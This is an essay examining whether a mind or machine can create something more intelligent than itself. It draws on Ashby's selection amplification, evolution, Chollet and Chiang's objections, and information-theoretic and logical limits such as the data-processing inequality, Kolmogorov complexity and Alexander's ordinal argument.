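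In *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, McMullin argues that von Neumann's real problem was how complexity could grow, and that self-copying was only a means to that growth. McMullin suggests that a solution would be a family of self-reproducing machines, from simple to very complicated, in which mutations can lead from any member to the others. Von Neumann's design provides such a family, because the same constructor can work from longer and longer descriptions. Random mutations are not guaranteed to find a path from the simple machines to the complicated ones. But the principle that nothing can make something greater than itself is supposed to hold for everything, so a single possible exception is enough to refute it.

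### Evolution as a counterexample

Evolution is a counterexample to this principle. Kelly points out in The Technium that natural selection is a very dumb process, in which organisms either survive to reproduce or do not. Over four billion years it turned single cells into animals with minds. If a process with no intelligence produced human intelligence, then something can produce a quality it lacks.

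Kelly also describes how a believer in intelligent design could defend the principle that nothing can make something greater than itself. On this view, a much greater intelligence lies behind the physical world, and human minds draw on it. What evolution appears to produce from something lesser really comes from this greater intelligence.

This reply does not show that people can't build a machine more intelligent than themselves. A design theorist who accepts it still has to agree that single-celled organisms had far more intelligent descendants, even if a hidden intelligence supplied the difference. If that intelligence can work through cells, it could presumably work through engineers and computers too. Someone who accepts the first but rejects the second needs a reason beyond the maker principle.

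*AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!*, by the engineer Robert Marks, tells of a trader who buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound and sells them at one. His accountant tells him he needs a bigger truck. Marks, who has written a book with the design theorist William Dembski, thinks that people who expect more computing power to produce superintelligence make the same mistake. He argues that computers only calculate, and that a fast one can do nothing a slow one could not do in principle, so extra speed will not create new ideas.

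Marks is right that speed alone is not enough. A faster MENACE would learn nothing if nobody played against it. But learning machines also take in data and the results of their own attempts, which can contain things their programmers did not know. Saying "in principle" also assumes that the slow computer has unlimited time. If it would need a million years to find an idea, a faster computer could be the only way to get it.

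A defender could also narrow the principle to say that no *mind* can make a greater mind. Evolution would then no longer be a counterexample, because it is not a mind. But people can start mindless processes of selection, and it would be strange if such a process could produce a great mind only when no mind had started it.

Nils Aall Barricelli set up processes of this kind on early computers, beginning in 1953 at the institute where von Neumann worked. *From Idea to Reality* describes a row of squares in which numbers copied themselves into other squares, sometimes with mutations. Under his first rules, nothing more complex than single numbers developed. He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another nearby. Groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, and some became parasites on others.

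By 1960 Barricelli was having groups of numbers play a simple game, Tac Tix, to settle contests for space. Part of each group's numbers served as its strategy. In several runs, the share of groups that played with some skill rose. In others it did not, and in one a parasite disrupted the progress. Barricelli wrote the rules of the game and the method of interpreting the numbers, but not the strategies. The play was too weak to show a machine surpassing its maker, but the experiments showed skill arising from selection that a person had started.

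Evolution is better evidence that a process can produce minds than that people can run such a process successfully. Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* emphasises that evolution used tremendous resources, and that people knew little about how to find the few programs that would behave intelligently. Ashby's reply that selection can be amplified is one reason to think people might need much less time than evolution did.

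### Chollet and the billions of brains

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, defended a version of the claim that does not depend on metaphysics. In a 2017 essay quoted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), he wrote that a human brain on its own cannot design an intelligence greater than itself. He called this "a purely empirical statement", because billions of people have lived and none has done it.

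Electronic computers date from the 1940s, so nearly all of the billions of people who have lived had no chance to try building an intelligent machine. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of the essay, objects that the same reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem. In 1900, it would have implied that nobody could build a working aeroplane.

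The words "on its own" also limit what can be concluded. In passages that MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes, Chollet says that civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and mathematics, will create superhuman AI. His claim is therefore about who the maker is. Mind Matters and Marks both use it to support the much stronger conclusion that machines cannot do what a single brain cannot. Chollet still lists building general intelligence among his primary interests on his website.

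Chollet's emphasis on civilisation even counts against the first premise of the maker principle. He points out that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop normal human abilities, and that much of what people call intelligence is in their tools and institutions. If a person's abilities come largely from the surrounding culture, a machine's abilities can too, so its engineers do not have to supply them.

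If society is the maker, a machine could surpass every individual and still fall short of society. Yudkowsky, who wrote the MIRI reply, thinks machines could surpass society too. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over countless games, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four strong players. Adding people to a group does not make it proportionally more intelligent.

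Both examples are board games, with fixed rules and a clear winner. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who thinks building AI is different should explain why. It is fair to ask this of someone who says it is impossible. But if nobody can explain the difference, the possibility stays open without becoming more likely.

Society's abilities also grow. In his reply, *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (Boaz, 2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that individual intelligence is rarely enough to change the world. But he notes that scientists use progress to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. So even if a society can give its machines only the abilities it has, it will have more to give them later.

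### Chiang and raising a person's IQ

In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang observes that many people have IQs of 130 and some have IQs of 160, but none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100. That ought to be easier than making something more intelligent than themselves. He adds that they can't make animals more intelligent either.

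Improving an existing brain is a very different job from building a new system. Nobody can breed or train a horse to run at 100 miles an hour, but engineers can build a car that goes faster than that. A surgeon cannot adjust the connections in a living brain one by one, test the result and undo the changes that made it worse, but gradient descent does something very like this to a neural network, adjusting billions of numbers at a time.

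The failure with human brains may not be permanent either. Nautilus suggests that selecting embryos by their genes, and perhaps editing those genes, could eventually raise human intelligence. This is only a forecast, but if it is right, people could do what Chiang says they cannot, without understanding how each gene affects thought.

The range of human IQs is also a poor guide to what is possible. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI reply that all people have nearly the same kind of brain, so human minds cover only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. The fact that the cleverest chimpanzees cannot build rockets does not show that no animal can. Hoel is sceptical about superintelligence but does not accept Chiang's argument.

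Chiang does have a good point against a different claim. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was criticising the idea of programs that design ever better versions of themselves without end. People who expect this sometimes assume that any sufficiently intelligent thing can make things more intelligent. That assumption is unsafe, because people can be highly intelligent without knowing how to make someone else more intelligent.

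### Kelly's threshold

Kelly accepts that evolution made greater things from lesser ones, but doubts that people can do the same with minds. His comparison with frogs in The Technium depends on the idea that a mind must reach some threshold before it can create a greater one. Frogs are below that threshold, and chimpanzees probably are too. People may differ from chimpanzees only in having enough imagination to picture a level they cannot reach.

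Kelly's threshold resembles von Neumann's critical size, but von Neumann's result does not show whether people are above Kelly's threshold, because his machines build from a description they already have. Kelly asks whether people can come up with the design of a greater mind.

When Kelly wrote, the evidence was a long list of expensive failures and one promising result, the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Kasparov in 1997. Kelly discounted even that victory, because Kasparov lost the second game after a move so brilliant that he thought a human must be behind it. But the move came from a machine, and chess engines have since become stronger than any human player. The attack on HAWK shows that the evidence is no longer confined to chess. Kelly's description of the record as bleak is out of date, though his doubt about the full range of human thought still has some force.

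Kelly also rejects the opposite extreme, that a mind past the threshold can create every possible mind, directly or through its creations. There is no evidence that it can, but people who want to build a mind greater than their own only need to be able to create one such mind.

Kelly's threshold may also be lower for someone who starts a learning process than for someone who designs a finished mind. Evolution had no intelligence, so a learning process does not need an intelligent maker. Setting one up deliberately does take intelligence, and more of it than frogs and chimpanzees have.

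## Ashby's reply that selection can be amplified

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby asked whether people of ordinary intelligence could build a machine that solves problems beyond the human intellect, and explained how they could deliberately use selection to do it. He expected little from looking for a genius instead, because intelligence tests had found few people with IQs above 150 and nobody above 200. Similarly, the Romans could never have matched the power of a steam engine by breeding stronger slaves.

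Ashby imagines a critic who puts the old objection in terms of selection. The critic argues that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. Ashby thinks this plausible enough to need a careful answer.

### The stoker and the steam engine

A machine can amplify a person's power, as when a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps every wheel in a factory turning. A medieval engineer who knew about levers, cogs and pulleys could have argued that this was impossible because no machine gives out more work than a person puts in.

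The stoker does this without breaking the law of conservation of energy, because the process has two stages. The stoker lifts the coal into the furnace, and then the coal burns, makes steam and turns the wheels. Energy is conserved in each stage, but one stage can involve far more energy than the other. Lifting a kilogram of coal by a metre takes about 10 joules, and burning it releases about 25 million.

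Ashby wanted to do the same with *selection*, by which he meant picking an acceptable answer out of a set of possibilities. A gardener can choose a sieve, which then picks the stones out of the soil for him. The directors of a large firm do something similar when they appoint a personnel manager, who then selects the staff.

This matters only if selection has much to do with intelligence. Ashby thought that solving a problem is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right answer, because producing possible answers is easy. A child could doodle the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. The equation has 13 symbols, and with 50 possible signs there are about 2<sup>73</sup> strings of that length. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation, in a suitable code, over 100,000 times a second. The doodling child is not a mathematician,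 because the child would just as readily write that the sum is 2. As the child learns mathematics, the child writes fewer equations, and more of them are correct.

### Counting selection in bits

Ashby measured selection in *bits*. One bit cuts the possibilities in half, so picking one item out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits.

His example is a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He decides on Green and asks his secretary to telephone. She finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory:

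$$\log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit} \qquad\qquad \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

The man and the secretary both selected Green, but she selected him from a much larger set. The man's one-bit selection determined her 15.6-bit selection, so Ashby concluded that some amplification had occurred.

A reader could fairly suspect that the amplification of selection is a trick of counting. Ashby's textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), includes an exercise on how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 printed dots, each with ten possible intensities, the answer is nearly 50,000 bits. If the Queen picks it from three finished drawings, the answer is 1.6 bits. Both answers are correct because the measure applies to the choice from a particular set, not to the stamp itself.

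The secretary's extra bits also have an obvious source, the work of whoever compiled the directory she uses. According to the textbook, the total selection can never exceed the sum of its stages. A two-bit selection from a pack of 52 cards followed by a three-bit selection makes five bits, but picking out a single card takes 5.7, and no arrangement of the stages will supply the missing 0.7. Ashby's method allows *supplementation*, in which a small selection brings in a larger one from somewhere else.

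Ashby changed his mind about whether to call this amplification. ashby.info's *Amplifier*, an index to his private journal, includes a 1952 note that he wanted a "selection-supplementer", not an amplifier that multiplies. In *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, he concluded in 1953 that the homeostat, his best-known machine, does not amplify, and in 1954 that it does. By the time of the textbook he thought both views were right, because the designer of a crane has to remember that its power comes from coal, while the people who need to unload a locomotive care only that they can now do it.

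A thermostat shows how selection can be amplified. Suppose someone keeps a water bath at a steady temperature by hand and has to correct it 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between heating and cooling, which is one bit of selection, so the person supplies 36,500 bits a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, a figure Ashby picked for illustration, the maker gets back about 36 times as much selection in the first year as they put in. The rest comes from the water, because its temperature determines whether the thermostat heats or cools.

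The critic is therefore right that selection must come from somewhere, but the designer need not be its only source, just as the designer need not be the whole of Descartes's total cause.

### Keeping what passes a test

The designer of a thermostat already knows the right response to every temperature. Ashby sought answers that the designer does not know by combining a source of possibilities with a test and a way of keeping whatever passes. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* describes the result as a loop in which one part generates alternatives and another checks them against a criterion until one meets it. The designer supplies the criterion but need not know all the alternatives.

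Ashby had already built a machine that works this way, the *homeostat*, which he describes in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four boxes, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each box sends the others a current that depends on how far its own magnet has swung from the centre, and these currents move the other magnets. Depending on how the connections are set, the magnets either return to the centre after a nudge or swing further and further out.

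The homeostat searches for a setting that brings its magnets back to the centre. Each of its four boxes has a switch with 25 positions, which makes 25<sup>4</sup>, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the electrical values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch in that box starts stepping through its positions. When the magnets settle, the switches stop, so the combination that worked stays in place.

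In one test, Ashby reversed a connection in a single box so that its current drove the magnet outwards. The first new switch position happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before a fourth worked. He also joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing until after he built the machine. The homeostat reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place but became unstable when he removed the fibre.

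Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary automatic pilot. If an engineer connects the automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will make a small roll worse, and will keep making it worse. An automatic pilot built like the homeostat would change its connections once the roll became large, and keep changing them until the aeroplane levelled out.

The 1956 paper turns the principle into a theorem. Suppose a selector changes the current trial at every step unless that trial passes the test. If the process ever settles on a trial, that trial must have passed, because otherwise the selector would have changed it. But the theorem does not guarantee that the process will settle, or that it will settle soon enough to be useful.

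Ashby hoped to use the method on social and economic problems. The designers would set limits, such as fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would look for a way of organising society that stayed within those limits. Stating the limits is much easier than finding such an arrangement, so the machine could go beyond its designers' abilities. But it would stop at the first arrangement that met the limits, even if that arrangement was intolerable in some way nobody had thought to rule out.

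The homeostat selects combinations of switch settings that its designer neither chose nor foresaw, so the critic's argument fails as a general rule. The machine does not surpass anyone, however, since a patient person could turn the switches by hand until the magnets settled.

### A chess player that revises its own criteria

Ashby applied the idea to chess at the 1952 cybernetics conference where he distinguished outplaying a designer from merely beating one. He had in mind a machine that judges positions by its own criteria and revises those criteria after wins and losses. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists the talk and a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*

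For example, a designer might start the machine with a bishop and a knight each worth three pawns. The machine tries valuing the bishop at three and a half, and keeps the change if it wins more games. As with MENACE, the designer has to supply a way of telling who has won, but not the right values.

A few extra wins are weak evidence that the new version is better. If the two versions are equally good and play 100 games without draws, the new one will still win 55 or more about 18 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 games, it will win 550 or more only about 0.1 per cent of the time. So a machine can find small improvements in judgment that its designer could not have suggested, but only by playing a great many games.

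Ashby compared the designer to a father who wants his son to become chess champion. If the father is a poor player and drills the boy in his own ideas, he will probably produce another poor player. He would do better to teach the boy the rules, find him plenty of good opponents and let him work out which ideas win. The father has then helped a great deal, but most of his son's skill has come from elsewhere.

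The comparison makes the designer's job look easier than it is, because the father did not have to design the boy's brain, which is already good at learning.

### The problem of time

Trying possibilities until one works could take far too long. Ashby considered a problem with 1,000 components, each of which can have any of 100 values. If the machine can test only complete answers, the number of possible trials is

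$$100^{1000} = 10^{2000}.$$

At one trial a second, this would take about 10<sup>1993</sup> years. A machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond would reduce the time to about 10<sup>1981</sup> years, which is no help. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most

$$100 \times 1000 = 100{,}000$$

trials, which at one a second takes a little over a day.

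The difference is whether the test shows that each part is right or only that the whole is. If a lock with 1,000 dials opens only when every dial is right, a burglar who has set 999 of them correctly gets no sign of it. But if each dial clicks at the right number, the burglar can set them one at a time.

*Design for a Brain* gives another example, in which someone watches passing cars for number plates ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If ten consecutive cars must show the digits in order, the watcher must wait for about 10 billion cars on average. If the watcher can first find a 0, then wait for a 1, and so on, the watcher needs about 100 cars. (Ashby wrote "about fifty", but each digit takes ten cars on average.) If the digits can come in any order, about 29 cars are enough. Crystals can form for a similar reason, because one molecule can join when it happens to be in the right position,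 whatever the others are doing.

A real problem is separable to the extent that its parts do not affect one another. Ashby described a changing system with equations of the form

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

and looked at the table of derivatives $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$. A zero in the table means that $x_j$ has no direct effect on $x_i$. If the variables divide into two groups, the table may have one of these forms:

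$$\begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & B \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ C & B \end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ and $B$ contain the effects within each group, and $C$ contains the effects of the first group on the second. In the table on the left, the groups are independent, so a solver can treat them as two smaller problems. In the table on the right, the solver can deal with the first group and then the second.

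Ashby thought this kind of independence was so common that people take it for granted. For example, turning a page does not usually change the lights or the speed of the clock. He had less evidence about economies, where wages, prices and investment clearly affect one another. He saw reason to believe that many social and economic variables stay constant for a while, which would make parts of the system temporarily independent, but he admitted that nobody had studied the question properly.

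Many problems are only partly separable. The best value for a bishop may depend on how the machine values pawns, so after changing one it may have to adjust the other again. A machine can also shorten its search if small changes in a setting cause small changes in the result, because it can then use a method like gradient descent instead of trying every value. Ashby considered chess unusually difficult in this respect, because moving a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position.

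Searching in a model can also be faster than searching in the world. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams took a few months to calculate where to look for Neptune, whereas Ashby thought a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime.

The fastest search rules out half the remaining possibilities at each step, so it needs only about $\log_2 N$ steps to search $N$ possibilities. Ashby estimates in his textbook that the visible universe contains about 10<sup>73</sup> atoms. At one step a second, halving would find a particular atom in just over four minutes. But someone must say which half the atom is in at each step, and for most unsolved problems nobody can answer the equivalent question.

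Ashby had shown that a huge number of combinations does not by itself make a problem hopeless, but not that his method would be fast enough for the problems he cared about. In the 1956 paper, he claimed only that the possibility was "still open".

### What randomness contributes

At the 1952 conference, Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, objected to Ashby's use of a random source and denied that randomness adds information.

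They were right about the random numbers themselves. A table of random digits contains nothing about chess, and there is no reason to expect a player to improve by changing their judgments according to the table without looking at the results. The information about chess comes from the games. If the machine learns only whether it won, lost or drew, each game gives it at most $\log_2 3$ bits, or about 1.6.

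The possibilities do not have to be random. Ashby explains in his textbook that a "random" source only has to be unrelated to the problem, so an agricultural experiment can use the digits of π. A systematic search is often faster. Turning over the cards in a shuffled pack one by one finds the ace of spades after 26.5 cards on average. Putting each wrong card back and reshuffling raises the average to 52, because cards already ruled out can be drawn again. The homeostat could also have worked through its combinations in numerical order.

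But Ashby was right that a random source answers one version of the critic's argument, which is that all the variety in the machine's trials comes from its designer. With a noisy vacuum tube attached, the machine can try things that nobody listed. Even if the designer does list every possibility, the machine still finds the answer by testing them, and the designer does not know the results in advance. So Bigelow and Wiesner's objection rules out randomness as the source of a chess machine's extra skill, but that skill could still come from the games it plays.

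### The environment as co-designer

Ashby drew the same conclusion in his 1952 article. According to the introduction to a 1981 reprint in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he was challenging an assumption behind the argument from design, that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put in. He argued that it can if it can use information from its own experience, and that its true designer is then the combination of its builder and the environment.

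The textbook applies this to mammals. Genes help build a young brain that can learn from its environment much of what they do not specify, so the adult can deal with more than its genes alone could have prepared it for. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby describes a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may spit at the fire, dab at it or walk almost into it. Later it settles at a distance where it is warm but does not get burnt. Its genes gave it the ability to learn the right distance, which depends on the fire.

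It may be impossible to say how much of the design came from each source. Ashby noted in his journal that a designer's share has a definite meaning only if no variety is lost on the way into the machine. A chess machine loses a great deal of variety, since many different sets of games could lead it to the same value for a bishop. Nobody could then say that its designer supplied a tenth of its skill and its opponents the rest.

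A designer who relies on the environment also has to choose it well. If the father in Ashby's comparison finds only weak opponents for his son, the boy may learn that reckless attacks win, and neither will discover the mistake until the boy plays someone good.

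## What information theory and logic rule out

Ashby concluded that a machine's selection has to come from somewhere, though not necessarily from its designer. Several theorems in information theory and logic set more exact limits on what a system can get from its source, and people have used them to argue that a machine cannot exceed its maker. If one of these arguments is sound, the third premise of the case for surpassing human intellect is false, because a known result would cap a learner at its makers' level.

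### Processing adds no information about the world

Suppose someone tosses a coin out of sight, and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports the result. Before the report, a listener has one bit of uncertainty about the coin. The report removes some of it, and the average reduction is the *mutual information* between the coin and the report:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the *entropy* of $X$, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Y$. For this witness the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

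Now a messenger passes the report on and garbles it 10 per cent of the time. The message is right 82 per cent of the time and carries only 0.32 bits about the coin. A perfect messenger would deliver all 0.53 bits, but no messenger who knows only the report could deliver more. This is the *data-processing inequality*. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

The proof counts the information that $Y$ and $Z$ together carry about $X$ in two ways:

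$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) \;=\; I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

The second term on the left is the information about $X$ that $Z$ adds for someone who already knows $Y$. It is zero, because all of $Z$'s information about $X$ came through $Y$. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot be larger than $I(X;Y)$.

The inequality means that a student who learns about Mars only from Tycho Brahe's journal cannot gain more information about Mars than the journal contains. The student can still understand Mars better than Brahe did, because the inequality limits the student to the information in the journal, not to Brahe's understanding of it.

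A learner can also get more data. If a second, independent witness is right 90 per cent of the time too, the two reports together carry 0.74 bits of information about the coin. The limit set by the first report no longer applies, because the listener isn't relying on that report alone.

### The length of the shortest program

Mutual information depends on probabilities, but *Kolmogorov complexity* applies to a single object, such as a string of digits or the text of a program. The complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$.

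A million zeros and the first million digits of π both have low complexity, because short programs can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because at most one string in 1,024 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. No program can compute the complexity $K(x)$ of every string $x$.

If a program $f$ turns $x$ into $f(x)$, then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

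for some constant $c$. To print $f(x)$, a programmer can take the shortest program for $x$, follow it with the shortest program for $f$, and add a few instructions to join them. There may be a shorter way, but the shortest way cannot be longer than this one. So a program's output cannot be much more complex than the program and its input put together.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports the stronger claim that a machine cannot output a machine more complex than itself, which is not quite true. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine copies itself and adds one to a model number each time. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first, so some of the descendants must be more complex.

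The increase is tiny, however. Matt Mahoney, who announced a draft paper on self-improving programs in a 2008 message headed *A model of RSI*, considered a program $P_1$ that writes a program $P_2$, which writes $P_3$, and so on, each better than the last at a fixed goal. To describe the program at stage $n$, it is enough to give the first program and the number $n$, with an instruction to keep running each new program until that stage. This gives

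$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + \log_2 n + 2\log_2 \log_2 n + c.$$

The two logarithmic terms give the number of bits needed to write down $n$ and mark where it ends. After a million rounds they come to about 29 bits, less than four letters of ordinary text. Yampolskiy infers from Mahoney's result that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The bound applies only if the programs receive nothing from outside. A program that copies a million coin tosses into its own code becomes about a million bits more complex. But related "non-growth" results by the mathematician Leonid Levin show that the tosses do not give it information about anything else. In the version in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), deterministic processing cannot increase the information in one object about another by more than a constant. According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, the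 chance that random processing gains $d$ bits is at most about $2^{-d}$, or about one in a million for 20 bits. This supports Bigelow and Wiesner, who told Ashby that randomness adds no information.

Liu (2025), in *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem*, uses the complexity bound to argue that a program cannot adapt to a new world by reasoning from its existing code and needs outside input. This is correct if the new world has nothing in common with what the program already contains. The argument does not rule out a learning program, because a learning program takes in outside input.

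Liu then makes a much more sweeping claim, that no fixed learning program can comprehend worlds beyond a certain complexity. The claim relies on Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every fixed system of proof has some level of complexity that it cannot prove any particular string exceeds. But a learner that finds a pattern has shown that its data are simpler than they looked, and the theorem does not limit proofs of that kind.

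### A maker who knows everything about the design

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) argues from logic, imagining an agent shut in an empty room that does nothing but state mathematical facts forever. The agent makes no mistakes and draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows. It is also mechanical, meaning that a computer program could list everything it knows.

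Alexander's scale of intelligence uses *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on past the finite. The first ordinal larger than every finite number is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The first ordinal after all of those is ω·2, and the sequence continues through ω² and far beyond.

Small programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. One that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it prints. So a program that runs forever and prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for ω.

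Nobody can reach ω, the first infinite ordinal, by adding one repeatedly. Someone has to notice the pattern and write a program that produces the whole sequence, and going much further takes new ideas of the same kind. Alexander therefore suggests that naming larger ordinals takes more intelligence. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal it knows a program for.

Now suppose that a maker, A, knows the complete code of a machine, B, and also knows that B is always right. A can write a program that runs B and prints every program that B knows to stand for an ordinal. Since B is always right, all of these programs do stand for ordinals. A's new program therefore stands for an ordinal larger than any B can name. A knows this, so A's level is higher than B's. For example, if B can name only the finite numbers, B's level is ω. A can name ω, so A's level is at least ω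 + 1.

Even if the scale doesn't measure intelligence, there can be no endless series of agents in which each agent knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For instance, any step down from ω lands on a finite number, from which only finitely many steps remain.

Alexander argues that a machine designing another machine would presumably know the new machine's code and want it to believe only truths. Under those assumptions, the designer could not make anything more intelligent than itself. Alexander notes that the logician Kurt Gödel anticipated the idea when he remarked that a creator must know all its creatures' properties because they have only the ones it gave them. Gödel's remark is very close to the maker principle.

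The assumption about truthfulness is the hardest to meet. Engineers don't have a language model's parameters until they have trained it. After training, they have a file with all of them, so in one sense they have the model's complete code. But they cannot be sure that everything it would conclude is true, and language models make mistakes. If B might be wrong, A's new program might print something that does not stand for an ordinal, and the proof fails.

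A machine can also learn after its maker has finished building it. Alexander replies that at any moment it will have made only finitely many observations, so someone could tell the maker what it had observed. The result would then hold for a maker who has been given the same observations, but the original question was about the maker as they were when they built the machine.

Alexander accepts another exception. If two designers each write part of a machine's code and keep that part secret from the other, neither knows the full code, and the machine could be more intelligent than both. Large engineering teams may come close to this without secrecy, because few members know the whole system in detail.

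### A short program that beats its author

The game of Nim shows that a machine can beat its maker without breaking any of these limits. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps contain three, four and five counters.

A programmer who knows the rules but not how to play well can write a program that searches for the best move. The program needs only the principle that a position is winning if some move leaves the opponent in a position that is not winning. A player who faces empty heaps has no move and has lost, so the program can work back from there. In Python, this takes six lines and fewer than 200 characters, or about 1,500 bits.

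There are 120 possible positions. The program finds that only one of the twelve opening moves wins, which is to take two counters from the heap of three. If the program moves first, it always wins. If the author moves first, the author has to find that move and then reply correctly every time. A casual player will usually make a mistake, and after one mistake the program cannot lose.

The data-processing inequality holds in this match, because the program has no information about the outside world beyond what its author typed. The complexity bound holds too, since a full description of the author would take far more than 1,500 bits. Alexander's conditions also hold for Nim, because the author knows the entire code and can prove that its answers are correct. The author could therefore work out everything the program works out if given unlimited time, but has only a few minutes and loses the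 match.

A program's complexity and skill can even change independently. If the author pastes a million random bits into the program as a comment, it becomes hundreds of times more complex but plays exactly as before. Changing the heaps to 30, 40 and 50 adds only three characters to the text but raises the number of positions to 64,821. With a few extra lines to store its results, the program still plays perfectly, and its author is much less likely to match it.

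In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates 10<sup>44</sup> organisms, makes them compete and prints out the winner. However capable the winner is, it is no more complex than the program, because running the program is enough to produce it. A few million random changes to the simulated organisms would make the system far more complex without any benefit.

In reply to one such argument against self-improvement, *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out that a better predictor can also be simpler. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measurements and draws straight lines between them. The second, which is shorter and more accurate, calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity.

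Alexander's scale has a similar weakness. If both sets of theorems are true, a short program that lists the very powerful theorems of set theory would rank far above one that lists the theorems of basic arithmetic. But a person could wait forever for either program to print something useful. Alexander also admits that some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals.

The theorems imply that if nobody reveals how a coin landed, a person who does not know cannot build a machine that does, however intelligent the machine is. But mathematical answers follow from the axioms, whether or not anyone has worked them out. Yudkowsky therefore argues that a closed system could learn an enormous amount of mathematics, and that looking at the stars would not help it much. He accepts that it still could not solve some problems, including some about the behaviour of quite small programs.

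### What limited computing time changes

The proofs treat anything a program could eventually print as already present in the program. That is reasonable for someone with unlimited computing time, but Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it gives the wrong answer for any real learner.

The main example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns chess by self-play. The rules of chess and the learning method are both short, so AlphaZero's complexity hardly changes as it trains. The source code for a version that has played one game can be almost the same as the code for a version that has played 10<sup>20</sup>, with only the number of games changed. But the second version has megabytes of useful chess knowledge stored in its parameters, so it would play noticeably better without further training.

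Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes computing time into account. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of some data within a fixed time limit. The total is the length of the program plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The program's length, which they call *epiplexity*, measures the structure that a learner with limited time can find in the data. The number of correction bits measures what still looks random to that learner.

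They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict the row 48 steps after a given starting row.

The models quickly learned to predict the results of rule 15 perfectly. They made no progress on rule 30, because its results looked random to them. On rule 54, they kept improving as they trained and learned a good deal of structure. Rules of the same length, run for the same number of steps, therefore gave the models very different amounts to learn. Kolmogorov complexity does not capture this difference, because all three rules have short descriptions.

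A learner may also need abilities that the source of its data never used. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a murder mystery. Its author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to solve the crime. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this. A program generated sequences of symbols from a full table of probabilities, so it never had to infer anything. A model saw each sequence and only part of the table, and it learned to use the part it could see and infer the rest from the sequence.

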